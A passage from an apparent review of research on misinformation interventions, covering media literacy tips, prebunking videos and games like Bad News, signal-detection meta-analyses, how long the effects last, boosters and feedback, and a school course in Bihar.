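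Comparing methods across separate trials has a similar problem, since a method can look good merely because its test was easy. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy led by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, avoids this by testing nine interventions, ranging from digital literacy tips to debunking, in the same setting and on the same pool of health and political headlines, with 33,233 Americans. The methods can be ranked fairly because differences in headlines or country can't explain why one beats another. The main finding was that a wide variety of them improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. Tips are therefore one of several methods that work, and some of the others teach no skill.

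A newer meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, measures ability more directly. It uses individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people to calculate d' and c for each person, and it covers media literacy as well as prebunking. The table gives its main estimates compared with no intervention, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. A fall in c again means more suspicion, although the paper uses the opposite sign.

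| Intervention | People who received it | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | +0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.16 to −0.05) |
| Writing letters of advice to older people | 1,458 | +0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) |
| Reminders to think about accuracy | 1,150 | +0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |

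The researchers conclude that media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true from false and only made them stricter. The evidence that people became stricter is good, but the claim that their ability did not improve is too strong. The interval for d' runs from −0.002 to 0.161, and if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 97% chance that the average effect is positive. The effect is very small, though. If people's d' scores vary by about one unit, as is plausible on short tests, a gain of 0.08 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.1, far below Huang and colleagues' 0.76 for discernment. Effects also varied between trials by about as much as the average effect, so some courses may not improve ability, or may even harm it.

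Prebunking did even worse in the same analysis, but Simchon, Zipori and colleagues dispute this result in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Pfänder and Altay, who are preparing a similar analysis, said in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025) that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true from false or just make them more sceptical.

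### Doubting true statements as well

The best-known warning about this side effect comes from Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation, media literacy tips or, in the control group, none of these. Everyone then rated three true and two false political claims on a four-point scale.

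Hoes and colleagues conclude that all their interventions reduced belief in false information but also made true information less credible. The results for media literacy were more mixed. Ordinary tips for spotting fake news lowered Americans' ratings of false claims by 0.14 points, close to the 0.20 that Guess and colleagues found, and did not significantly lower their ratings of true ones. In Poland, the tips had no significant effect on either. Hoes and colleagues also tested tips for spotting partisan bias, which they hoped would avoid general scepticism. Instead, ratings of true claims fell by 0.10 points in the United States and 0.16 in Poland, without a significant fall for false claims in either country. In Hong Kong, none of the interventions had a significant effect.

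Neither set of tips significantly changed discernment in the United States or Poland, and all the American effects had disappeared a week later. Hoes and colleagues later amended their declaration of interests to disclose funding from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Ordinary tips may slightly reduce trust in true statements, and the results of both trials are consistent with such a loss. Each American group had fewer than 300 people, too few to detect a small fall reliably. Guess and colleagues had more than eight times as many people in each group and found a fall of 0.046 points in trust in true news.

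Psychologists explain such losses with truth-default theory, which *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* applies to news. The theory holds that people normally believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Training that arouses suspicion would therefore help them spot false messages but also make them doubt true ones. However, people who judge headlines in experiments already tend to doubt them, as the untrained Americans did in the trial of Facebook's tips.

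### The net gain when most items are true

Hoes and colleagues argue that even a slight rise in scepticism can do more harm than good, because people encounter far more reliable news than misinformation. Facebook's tips raised the hit rate by 7 points and the false alarm rate by 2. If the average media literacy intervention changed d' and c in the same untrained Americans by the amounts in the newer meta-analysis, it would raise their hit rate by 5.0 points and their false alarm rate by 2.6. The next table shows the effect of both over 1,000 items.

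| Share of items that are false | Facebook's tips: extra catches / extra false alarms | Net change in correct judgements | Average intervention: extra catches / extra false alarms | Net change in correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 / 10 | +25 | 25 / 13 | +12 |
| 30% | 21 / 14 | +7 | 15 / 19 | −4 |
| 10% | 7 / 18 | −11 | 5 / 24 | −19 |

The tips improve overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of items are false. For the average intervention, the threshold is about 35%. Experiments often use equal numbers of true and false items, which makes almost any course look worthwhile.

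These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. When 10% of items are false, Facebook's tips lead to about 2.6 false alarms for every extra false item caught. That may be acceptable for someone who responds to doubt with a quick search, but it is a bad trade-off for someone who responds by ignoring the news altogether. The calculations also assume that people would react to a feed with few false items as they do in an experiment.

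The balance might be better for chatbot answers, at least on some topics. Forum AI found errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections. At that rate, Facebook's tips would do more good than harm, and the average intervention would do about as much good as harm. But this assumes that advice about headlines works equally well on chatbot answers, which none of these trials tested.

### How defenders of the courses reply

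Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that general scepticism may be partly an artefact, because people become more suspicious when a study shows them more false items than true ones. That could explain some results, but probably not all. Guess and colleagues showed people two mainstream headlines for every false one, along with some from hyperpartisan sites, and ratings of mainstream news still fell. A trial of tips on cancer news also used two accurate items for each inaccurate one, and the tips made people more sceptical of both (*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*).

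They also argue that a little more doubt may be healthy, because reputable outlets sometimes publish sensational or misleading headlines. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically true but implied that the vaccination caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. This defence is fair when the test items are real headlines, but weaker for the plain true claims that Hoes and colleagues used.

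A different design might also improve the courses. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* describes an experiment in Hungary in which young adults wrote advice about misinformation to older relatives. Four weeks later, they rated fake political news as less accurate than the control group did (d = 0.27) but rated real political news the same (d = 0.00). So training can reduce belief in falsehoods without making people doubt real news. However, the pooled estimate for letter-writing shows greater strictness and no clear gain in ability.

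Feedback is another candidate. Van der Linden and colleagues report that telling people how well they did can counteract unwanted scepticism. This makes sense, because someone who learns that they rejected three true stories has a reason to be less suspicious. The result from Pakistan is consistent with this. However, only 57 people in the newer meta-analysis received feedback as a separate intervention, which is far too few to settle the question.

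Pfänder and Altay doubt that teaching is the right remedy. People in experiments already do fairly well without it, so they may fall for falsehoods elsewhere because they aren't trying, and changing their motivation may help more. Payment for correct answers improved d' more than media literacy training did and did not make people more suspicious, which supports this view. But an experimenter can pay for correct answers only because someone has already checked the items. A person reading an unchecked claim gets no such reward, and even a motivated reader may be unable to judge it from the text alone.

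## Prebunking: showing people the trick in advance

Prebunking teaches people what to look for before they see a false claim. It comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. McGuire showed people weak arguments against a belief they already held, along with rebuttals. A later strong attack on the belief persuaded these people less than it persuaded those who had read only supporting arguments or nothing at all, as Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*.

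An inoculation consists of a warning, a weakened example and a refutation. The warning tells people that someone will try to mislead them. This creates what the theory calls threat, the recognition that one's position is vulnerable. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes threat as the difference between inoculation and literacy training, and suggests that people need enough of it to start defending themselves but do not necessarily benefit from more. The example then shows the misleading argument in a form too weak to persuade, and the refutation explains what is wrong with it.

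In a typical experiment, people rate how certain they are of a true claim, receive the inoculation and rate the claim again. They then read a persuasive attack on the claim and rate it a third time. The inoculation has worked if they lose less certainty than people who did not receive it. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of inoculation studies with an average effect of 0.43. But this procedure tests whether people keep a belief they already hold, and a reader who meets an unfamiliar statement may have no existing belief about it.

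A prebunk can deal with a particular claim or with a technique. If officials expect a rumour that dead people are voting, they can explain in advance why it is false. But they have to anticipate the rumour, and their explanation may not help with the next one. A lesson about a technique, such as blaming one group for a complicated problem, could in principle help with any claim that uses that technique.

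Prebunks also differ in how much work people have to do. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a ready-made refutation, while in active inoculation they help produce it, which should take more thought and might make the effect last longer. Szabó and colleagues compared three treatments on 65 people: reading about a health topic, researching and writing a refutation, and debating with a chatbot. Debating with the chatbot produced the most resistance after the researchers adjusted for people's initial susceptibility, but they call its advantage "nuanced", and the sample was small.

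### Prebunking a claim: rumours about the 2024 election

The largest recent test of prebunking particular claims, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the material. Some voters learned why rumours about non-citizens voting were false, and others learned the same about rumours that the voter rolls were full of dead or impossibly old people. About nine in ten discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. A control group received AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote.

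Everyone then read two real published articles that promoted the rumours on their topic, and rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. Average agreement was about 4.7 before the experiment. It rose by about 0.19 points in the control group and fell by about 0.13 in the prebunked group, a difference of 0.32. When 4,385 of the voters answered again after the election, the difference was 0.20. The immediate effect went in the same direction among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Linegar and colleagues found no large difference between chatbot and article, but only 624 people were assigned to articles, too few to detect a small difference.

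These changes are modest, and most people kept their beliefs. But the prebunk also reduced agreement with rumours on the other topic, which it had not mentioned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Perhaps that drop was larger because people had not read two articles promoting those rumours immediately beforehand.

The spillover could mean that people learned something general about election rumours, or that they became readier to dismiss any claim that an election had gone wrong, including a true one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it included no true reports of election problems. Confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points immediately after the prebunk, which is some evidence against a general rise in distrust. That gain was no longer clear after the election, when people's confidence depended heavily on whether their side had won.

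### Prebunking a technique: a ninety-second video

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each covers one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating, or ad hominem attacks, which target a person instead of what the person said.

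The 90-second video on incoherence opens with a warning about misleading messages, followed by an explanation of the technique and some harmless, funny examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Participants then rate ten invented social media posts with the names and pictures blacked out. Each post either uses the technique or is a neutral counterpart of similar length and content. Participants use a seven-point scale to say whether the post is incoherent, whether it is trustworthy and whether they would share it. The control group rates posts in the same way after a video about freezer burn.

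The researchers randomly assigned 6,464 Americans to these videos across six experiments. The table shows the videos' effect, in Cohen's d, on the gap between participants' ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
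| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.11 (may be chance) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The first column probably overstates how well the videos work, because someone who has just watched a video about false dichotomies knows what the term means, while someone who watched one about freezer burn may not. Rating trustworthiness doesn't depend on knowing the term, and the effects on those ratings are about a third to two thirds as large. Roozenbeek and colleagues compare their recognition effects with the 0.20 that Facebook's tips achieved for false headlines, but the trustworthiness effects are a fairer comparison, and most of them are close to 0.20.

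The researchers also chose the manipulative posts for the technique they used, whether or not they were false, and some made no claim that anyone could check. The experiments therefore show that people can learn to recognise a trick and put less trust in posts that use it, which is useful but different from telling true from false.

### The same videos as YouTube advertisements

The researchers also ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as YouTube ads. Within 24 hours, they asked some viewers one question, which was to identify the technique used in a headline. Answers came from 11,432 viewers and 11,200 people who had not seen the videos.

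Viewers did slightly better, by about 5% on average. Cohen's h, an effect size for the difference between two percentages, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. The false dichotomy video had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). Results also depended heavily on the headline. Viewers were clearly better at recognising the false choice between improving education and dealing with street crime (0.21), but no better at spotting emotional language in a headline about an airline's heartwarming treatment of its passengers (0.01).

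Even this small gain is uncertain. The test had no neutral statements to reveal false alarms. YouTube also showed the skippable advertisements to about 5.4 million people, of whom fewer than one in five watched for at least 30 seconds. The trained group came only from those viewers, while the control group consisted of similar users who had never had the chance to skip. People patient enough to watch an advertisement may also answer questions more carefully.

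The videos cost about five cents a view, so even a small benefit could justify them. But *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* notes that most research has tested the logic of inoculation, and that there is surprisingly little evidence it works in real-world settings, even though technology companies have already shown such material to millions of people.

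### Bad News: learning the tricks by using them

*Bad News* is a free browser game in which the player creates fake news. People have played it more than a million times. The player reads posts in the style of Twitter and picks what to publish next, while two meters track followers and credibility. Misleading choices bring rewards, and the game nudges players who refuse to mislead back towards those choices. A player whose credibility falls to zero loses.

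The player earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people or organisations, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents, and trolling, which means baiting people into an angry reaction. Earning all six takes about 15 minutes. A shorter game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, covers three techniques in about five minutes. Both games are a form of active inoculation, because players figure out for themselves how the tricks work.

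In many of the studies, players rated the same few news items before and after the game. In the first large study, the game seemed to work as a prebunk should, because players rated the false items clearly less reliable afterwards while their ratings of the true items barely changed.

### What the 2023 meta-analysis can and cannot tell us

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies of prebunking with 42,530 participants. Prebunking made misinformation seem less credible to participants (d = −0.36) and true information seem more credible (0.20), and it improved discernment by 0.20.

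The results for health were weaker. Prebunking reduced how credible people found health misinformation by 0.28 and their willingness to share it by 0.19, but did not significantly improve discernment (d = 0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.18). Only two of the 15 health studies contributed to the discernment estimate, so it is weak evidence that prebunking fails for health. Most of the health studies also used graphics rather than videos or games.

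The analysis has serious problems as well. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) report that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the estimate for the credibility of misinformation should not have been included. They also found implausible sample sizes and interventions wrongly labelled as active or passive, so the analysis can't establish which type works better. In a correction published that month, Lu and colleagues acknowledged that they had included non-randomized research and reconstructed some effect sizes from incomplete information, but they listed changes only to the description of the methods.

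The rise in the credibility of true information would be good evidence that prebunking does not spread distrust, but at least 41% of the weight in that estimate comes from studies that should not have been included. The overall estimate for discernment has fewer known faults. Loughnan and colleagues say it omits at least two eligible studies, but do not object to the 12 it includes. However, those 12 come from only five articles, and they measure discernment as a difference between ratings, not with d' or AUC.

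### Skill or suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the original answers from five papers on the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They measured people's ability to tell true news from fake with AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) and their suspicion with an index from −1 (judging everything true) to 1 (judging everything false). The table gives their results for the largest study and for the four experiments that had a control group.

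| Experiment | Group | People | AUC before and after | Suspicion before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 | Players | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | Players | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | Control | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | Players | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | Control | 60 | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
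| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | Players | 54 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| | Control | 56 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | Players | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | Control | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In the four controlled experiments, suspicion rose by 0.15 to 0.30 among players and by only 0.03 to 0.07 in the control groups. Ability hardly changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games made people more inclined to call any news false, but no better at telling which news was false. The games were therefore like course B in the worked example. They add that doubting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood, since someone who rejects good evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may do more harm than someone who thinks phone masts cause the disease.

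There is strong evidence that players became more suspicious, but weaker evidence that their ability did not improve at all. On these rounded figures, AUC changed more favourably for players than for the control group in all four experiments, by 0.01 to 0.03. With so few players, such small differences could easily be chance, but the results are as compatible with a slight benefit as with none.

The largest study found a gain, but it had no control group. Its two true headlines had also received so much news coverage that players rated them near the top of the scale before playing. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, argue that this made it impossible to properly measure the game's effect on ability.

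### How the defenders answered

One reply is that the apparent suspicion comes from the choice of test items. In the before-and-after test described earlier, ratings fell clearly for only one of the two true posts. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden also consider the average fall, from 5.35 to 5.18 on a seven-point scale, harmless because players still thought the true posts reliable. But two posts are too few to settle the question.

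In the more important reply, Simchon and colleagues applied the critics' own method, signal detection theory, to 33 prebunking experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and that neither made people more suspicious overall. These results contradict both of the critics' conclusions about games and are based on far more data.

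Tom Stafford, who writes a newsletter about psychology, calls the result a clear but not decisive signal in *Helping people spot misinformation*. He praises the open data and preregistration, but worries because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. Pooling them would not remove any flaw they share, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood. The same worry applies to the critics' 2023 reanalysis, which used experiments by the same group.

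Stafford also cites Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation increases scepticism without increasing skill. But they did not test prebunking, so their results show only that similar interventions can have this side effect. The pooled analysis of individual answers from 30 experiments is more relevant, and it found that prebunking did even worse than media literacy training. Two large analyses that use the same kind of mathematics therefore reach different conclusions, and a likely reason is that they include different experiments.

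New experiments have not supported the game *Bad News*. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found a solid improvement in ability (d = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Neither ability (d = 0.04) nor suspicion (d = 0.10) changed significantly, though a study of this size could still have missed an improvement in ability of up to about d = 0.2.

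Seabrooke and colleagues also list a Canadian experiment by a separate team, in which 353 undergraduates became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. In a study of 516 Swedish pupils, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues call this gain negligible (d = 0.06), but an effect that small could not be as statistically significant as they report in a sample of that size, so the true d is probably higher. The Swedish study had no control group, so the game may not explain all of the gain.

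### Which forms of prebunking survive

Of the prebunking methods in dispute, the videos have the strongest support. Their experiments randomly assigned people, used about as many neutral posts as manipulative ones, and found effects on trust as well as on recognition. The signal detection analysis by Simchon and colleagues also supports them. But the videos still need a convincing demonstration outside the laboratory and more tests by people who did not help make them.

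*Bad News* on its own is a poor way to help readers judge truth. It may help slightly, but in several experiments it also made players more suspicious. Adding feedback might improve the results. In an experiment with 2,558 people that Seabrooke and colleagues summarise, those who did feedback exercises after the game got slightly better at telling true from false (d = 0.06), while those who only played did not. Suspicion also rose less with feedback (0.16 against 0.35). The game may fall short on its own partly because it is almost entirely about spotting false news and gives little practice in recognising true news.

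Prebunking a specific claim reduces belief in it, and the election experiment found that some of the effect lasted beyond the first survey. The next section discusses how long prebunking lasts without reminders.

### Why the false item needs a trick

Part of the disagreement is about what prebunking is for. Van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation by whether a claim shows evidence of manipulation, not by whether a fact checker has found it false. They argue that the most harmful material is often misleading without being completely false. Under this definition, a person who learns to recognise scapegoating has learned to detect misinformation. But if the goal is to tell false claims from true ones, scapegoating is a clue whose value depends on how often it appears in false statements compared with true ones.

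Suppose a certain technique appears in 60% of false items and 10% of true ones. A reader who recognises it perfectly but judges by nothing else flags exactly those items, which gives a d' of 1.53, the same as after course A. If the technique is equally common in true and false items, d' is 0, however well the reader recognises it. Seabrooke and colleagues suspect that something like this limits *Bad News*, since reputable newspapers also publish polarising coverage.

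Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested what happens when misinformation doesn't use the techniques people have been taught to spot. In one experiment, 1,216 people played *Bad News* and rated real examples of misinformation, nearly all of which used a technique from the game. Their reliability ratings fell by 0.37 standard deviations. In another, 968 players rated false headlines that did not explicitly use any of the techniques, and their accuracy ratings fell by only 0.10. For one of the two sets of headlines, the fall was not significant.

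The researchers call the smaller effect partial "cross-protection", because some resistance carries over to falsehoods the game did not cover. They say the effect was probably so small because the techniques were missing, and acknowledge that the game aims to teach manipulation techniques, not to help people separate true from false. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because they used different items and asked different questions. Discernment also improved by about the same small amount in both (0.10 and 0.08), partly because players in the first experiment also came to trust true posts less. So the techniques clearly helped players doubt the false posts, but these experiments don't show that they helped players tell false posts from true ones.

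A prebunk therefore works only if somebody knows the false claim in advance and can refute it, or if the claim uses a recognisable trick that is rarer in true statements. The police report's sentence about a match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv met neither condition. It contained no emotional language, scapegoat or false choice, and nobody could have warned officers about the match because it had never taken place.

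## How long training lasts and what it carries over to

Most experiments test people within minutes of training, on items much like those in the lesson. Outside the laboratory, people meet false statements months later, on subjects the training didn't cover. The effects of training therefore have to last and carry over to new material, which psychologists call transfer. Most trials provide little evidence about either. Lu and colleagues note that most of the prebunking research they reviewed did not track how effects fade.

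### A month after a prebunk

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tracked how the effects of training fade in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans and preregistered each one by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

The first experiment tested a written prebunk about climate change. Its 1,825 participants estimated what share of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate (the right answer is 97%). A misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who read the prebunk just before the petition, the average rose from 85% to 92%. Other groups saw the petition 8 or 29 days after the prebunk.

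In the second experiment, 674 people rated the reliability of misleading posts after some of them had played *Bad News*. The other three experiments used the video about emotional language and measured how well viewers told manipulative posts from neutral ones. Some participants also received a booster (a short reminder or repeat of the training) after eight or nine days. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d relative to people who had no training. The last row comes from the final video experiment.

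| Training | Straight after | 8 or 9 days later | 29 days later, no booster | 29 days later, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (may be chance) | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The text lost half its effect in eight days, but only about a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. If the effect had kept fading at the initial rate, the effect size (d) would have been below 0.1 by day 29. The evidence that any effect remained on day 29 is modest, because a second, Bayesian analysis provided only weak support for it.

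The game's effect seems to have faded faster, but this experiment was too small to show that it had gone. Dropouts left each group with about 135 people instead of the planned 220. The game format may not be the reason for the faster fading. The text group was taught a fact and tested on that fact, while the game group was taught six techniques and tested on new posts. Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effects of texts faded faster than those of games when both taught techniques.

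The results for the video seem to conflict. In the final experiment, most of its effect remained after a month, yet Maertens and colleagues also report that without a booster it lost significance within two weeks. The experiments' different designs probably explain this. Everyone in the final experiment took the test straight after the video and again a month later, while each person in the first video experiment took it only once, either immediately or two weeks later.

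### When the test is part of the training

A test straight after a lesson works as practice because people have to recall and apply what they learned. The first experiment in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) had 503 participants. Some watched a prebunking video and rated social media posts immediately and again 48 hours later, while others watched it and rated posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, viewers who had taken the immediate test were still better at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones than a control group that had not seen the video (d = 0.42), but the other viewers were no better than the control group (d = 0.01).

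A second experiment, which used a game and had 673 participants, gave very similar results and showed that the immediate test strengthened people's memory of the lesson. Similarly, in an earlier trial of *Bad News*, the effect lasted when players took regular tests but disappeared over two months when they did not, according to the review *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*.

This makes many follow-up results look better than they should. The Americans who kept a third of their gain from Facebook's tips, for example, had also rated headlines right after reading the tips. People who read the same tips in their news feed and took no test may have kept less. The climate experiment avoids this problem because each person was tested only once.

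One recent field study suggests that the effect of a video can last much longer without formal practice. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 young British Instagram users. They then used an Instagram poll to test users on an invented headline that used fear to manipulate readers. Users who had seen the video were 21 percentage points more accurate than the control group, and the effect held five months later. But the poll tested only one headline, which was manipulative, so viewers may have become more suspicious rather than more skilled. It also recorded only the people who chose to answer.

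### What a booster should contain, and when to give it

Maertens and colleagues propose a memory-motivation model, which gives threat a smaller role than classical inoculation theory does. In this model, the warning motivates people to pay attention, which helps them remember the lesson, and remembering it lets them spot a trick weeks later. The effect then fades mainly because people forget.

The final video experiment tested this by giving groups different boosters after nine days. A threat booster used emotional music and warned about manipulation without explaining how it works. A memory booster explained the technique again without the music or the warning. A third group watched the original video again. After 29 days, the memory booster had the largest effect (d = 0.44), compared with 0.26 for the threat booster, 0.25 for the repeated video and 0.23 for no booster. The gap between the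 memory booster and no booster is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The threat booster's failure fits the model, but the repeated video's failure does not. Watching the video again raised scores on a 12-question memory quiz by 0.66 points, slightly more than the memory booster did (0.54), yet it barely helped people spot manipulation. In the other experiments, rereading the climate text and playing a five-minute version of *Bad News* also clearly improved memory of the lesson, but neither clearly increased resistance beyond the training alone. Boosters reliably help people remember a lesson, but the evidence that they help people use it comes mainly from one video.

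If people forget fastest at first, as the model implies, the first booster should come early, and later ones can be further apart. Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of inoculation shrank from the start, contrary to an older theory that it needs some days to take full effect, which would be a reason to wait. But they gave every booster after about the same interval, so they did not test whether an earlier one works better. The results of Capewell and colleagues suggest that nine days may be too late for someone who has had no practice, and that the best first booster may be a short test at the end of the lesson.

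### Practice with feedback

People who take a test without seeing the answers can rehearse their mistakes as well as their skills. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) examined whether telling people how they did makes the practice more useful. In two randomized experiments, everyone played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts, but only some received feedback on their ratings. A week later, everyone again rated the posts they had seen before the game, without feedback. Because all groups took the same immediate test, any difference between them beyond chance must be due to the feedback.

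In the first experiment, with 191 people, players who got no feedback rated misinformation 0.14 standard deviations less reliable after the game than before, and rated real news about the same. Feedback lowered ratings of misinformation by a further 0.56 standard deviations and raised ratings of real news by 1.03. However, players who got feedback earned praise only for extreme answers, such as rating misinformation 1 or 2 out of 7. They may have just learned to use the ends of the scale, which can inflate discernment scores.

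The second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, compared three kinds of feedback. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each changed ratings a week later beyond the effect of playing the game.

| Feedback | Misinformation | Real news |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, plus an exercise in naming the technique | −0.21 (may be chance) | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, plus the ideal rating (1 or 7) | −0.71 | +0.74 |

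Showing the ideal rating had the largest effect, but it also taught people to choose extreme numbers. Simple feedback counted any answer on the correct side of the midpoint as right, so its smaller gains are more convincing. Naming the technique, the skill prebunks try to teach, added nothing, perhaps because it distracted people from judging reliability. All these results depend on only three real news posts.

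Leder and colleagues also added a feedback exercise to the public versions of two games. In *Harmony Square*, where players disrupt a peaceful town with disinformation, the exercise warned those who rejected a real headline that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". Ratings of real news fell by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale among players without feedback but rose by 0.77 among those with it. Ratings of misinformation fell less with feedback (0.19 points against 0.38). The exercise therefore helped mainly by reducing unnecessary suspicion, although the comparison was not randomized because the two groups played in different months. When 419 *Bad News* players with feedback rated headlines from the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, their ability to tell real headlines from false ones, measured by AUC, did not clearly improve.

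Feedback might work without a game. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tested this in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* with 282 people, some of whom only practised on true and false news with feedback. Leder and colleagues describe earlier results for feedback alone as mixed.

### Six hours of lessons in Bihar

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from a much longer course in Bihar, India's poorest state. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state agency that offered a free certificate course to students aged 13 to 18. In 583 villages, 13,592 students signed up without knowing which subject they would study. The researchers then randomly assigned about half the villages to lessons on misinformation and the rest to a course of the same length in conversational English. Randomizing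 so many villages makes this design far stronger than that of the lateral reading trial that randomized six schools.

The course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The first session covered what misinformation is and what harm it does, the second biases and critical thinking, and the third ways to judge sources and verify claims, such as searching for the origin of an image. In the last session, students learned about vaccines and acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a false claim. All the main examples were about health. Teachers relied on discussion and printed sheets because few students had internet access. Students in the two groups attended three of the four sessions on average, or about four and a half hours.

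In the weeks after the course, the researchers asked students to rate four true and four false health claims. The trained group scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the control group on discernment, which here combines doubting false claims and accepting true ones. That figure includes students who missed some or all of the lessons. Belief that cow urine cures COVID-19 fell the most, by 0.44 standard deviations.

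About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students and one parent or guardian of each. They also asked the students about political stories that had spread during the 2024 general election, a subject the course had deliberately avoided. The table shows the differences between the trained and control groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Group and topic | Discernment | Doubting false claims | Accepting true claims |
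|---|---|---|---|
| Students, health | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.06 (may be chance) |
| Students, politics | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 (may be chance) |
| Parents, health | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 (may be chance) |

The students kept most of their gain, although their ability to judge sources faded more (from 0.21 to 0.10). The first survey may have served as practice, but it was short compared with the several hours of lessons and homework.

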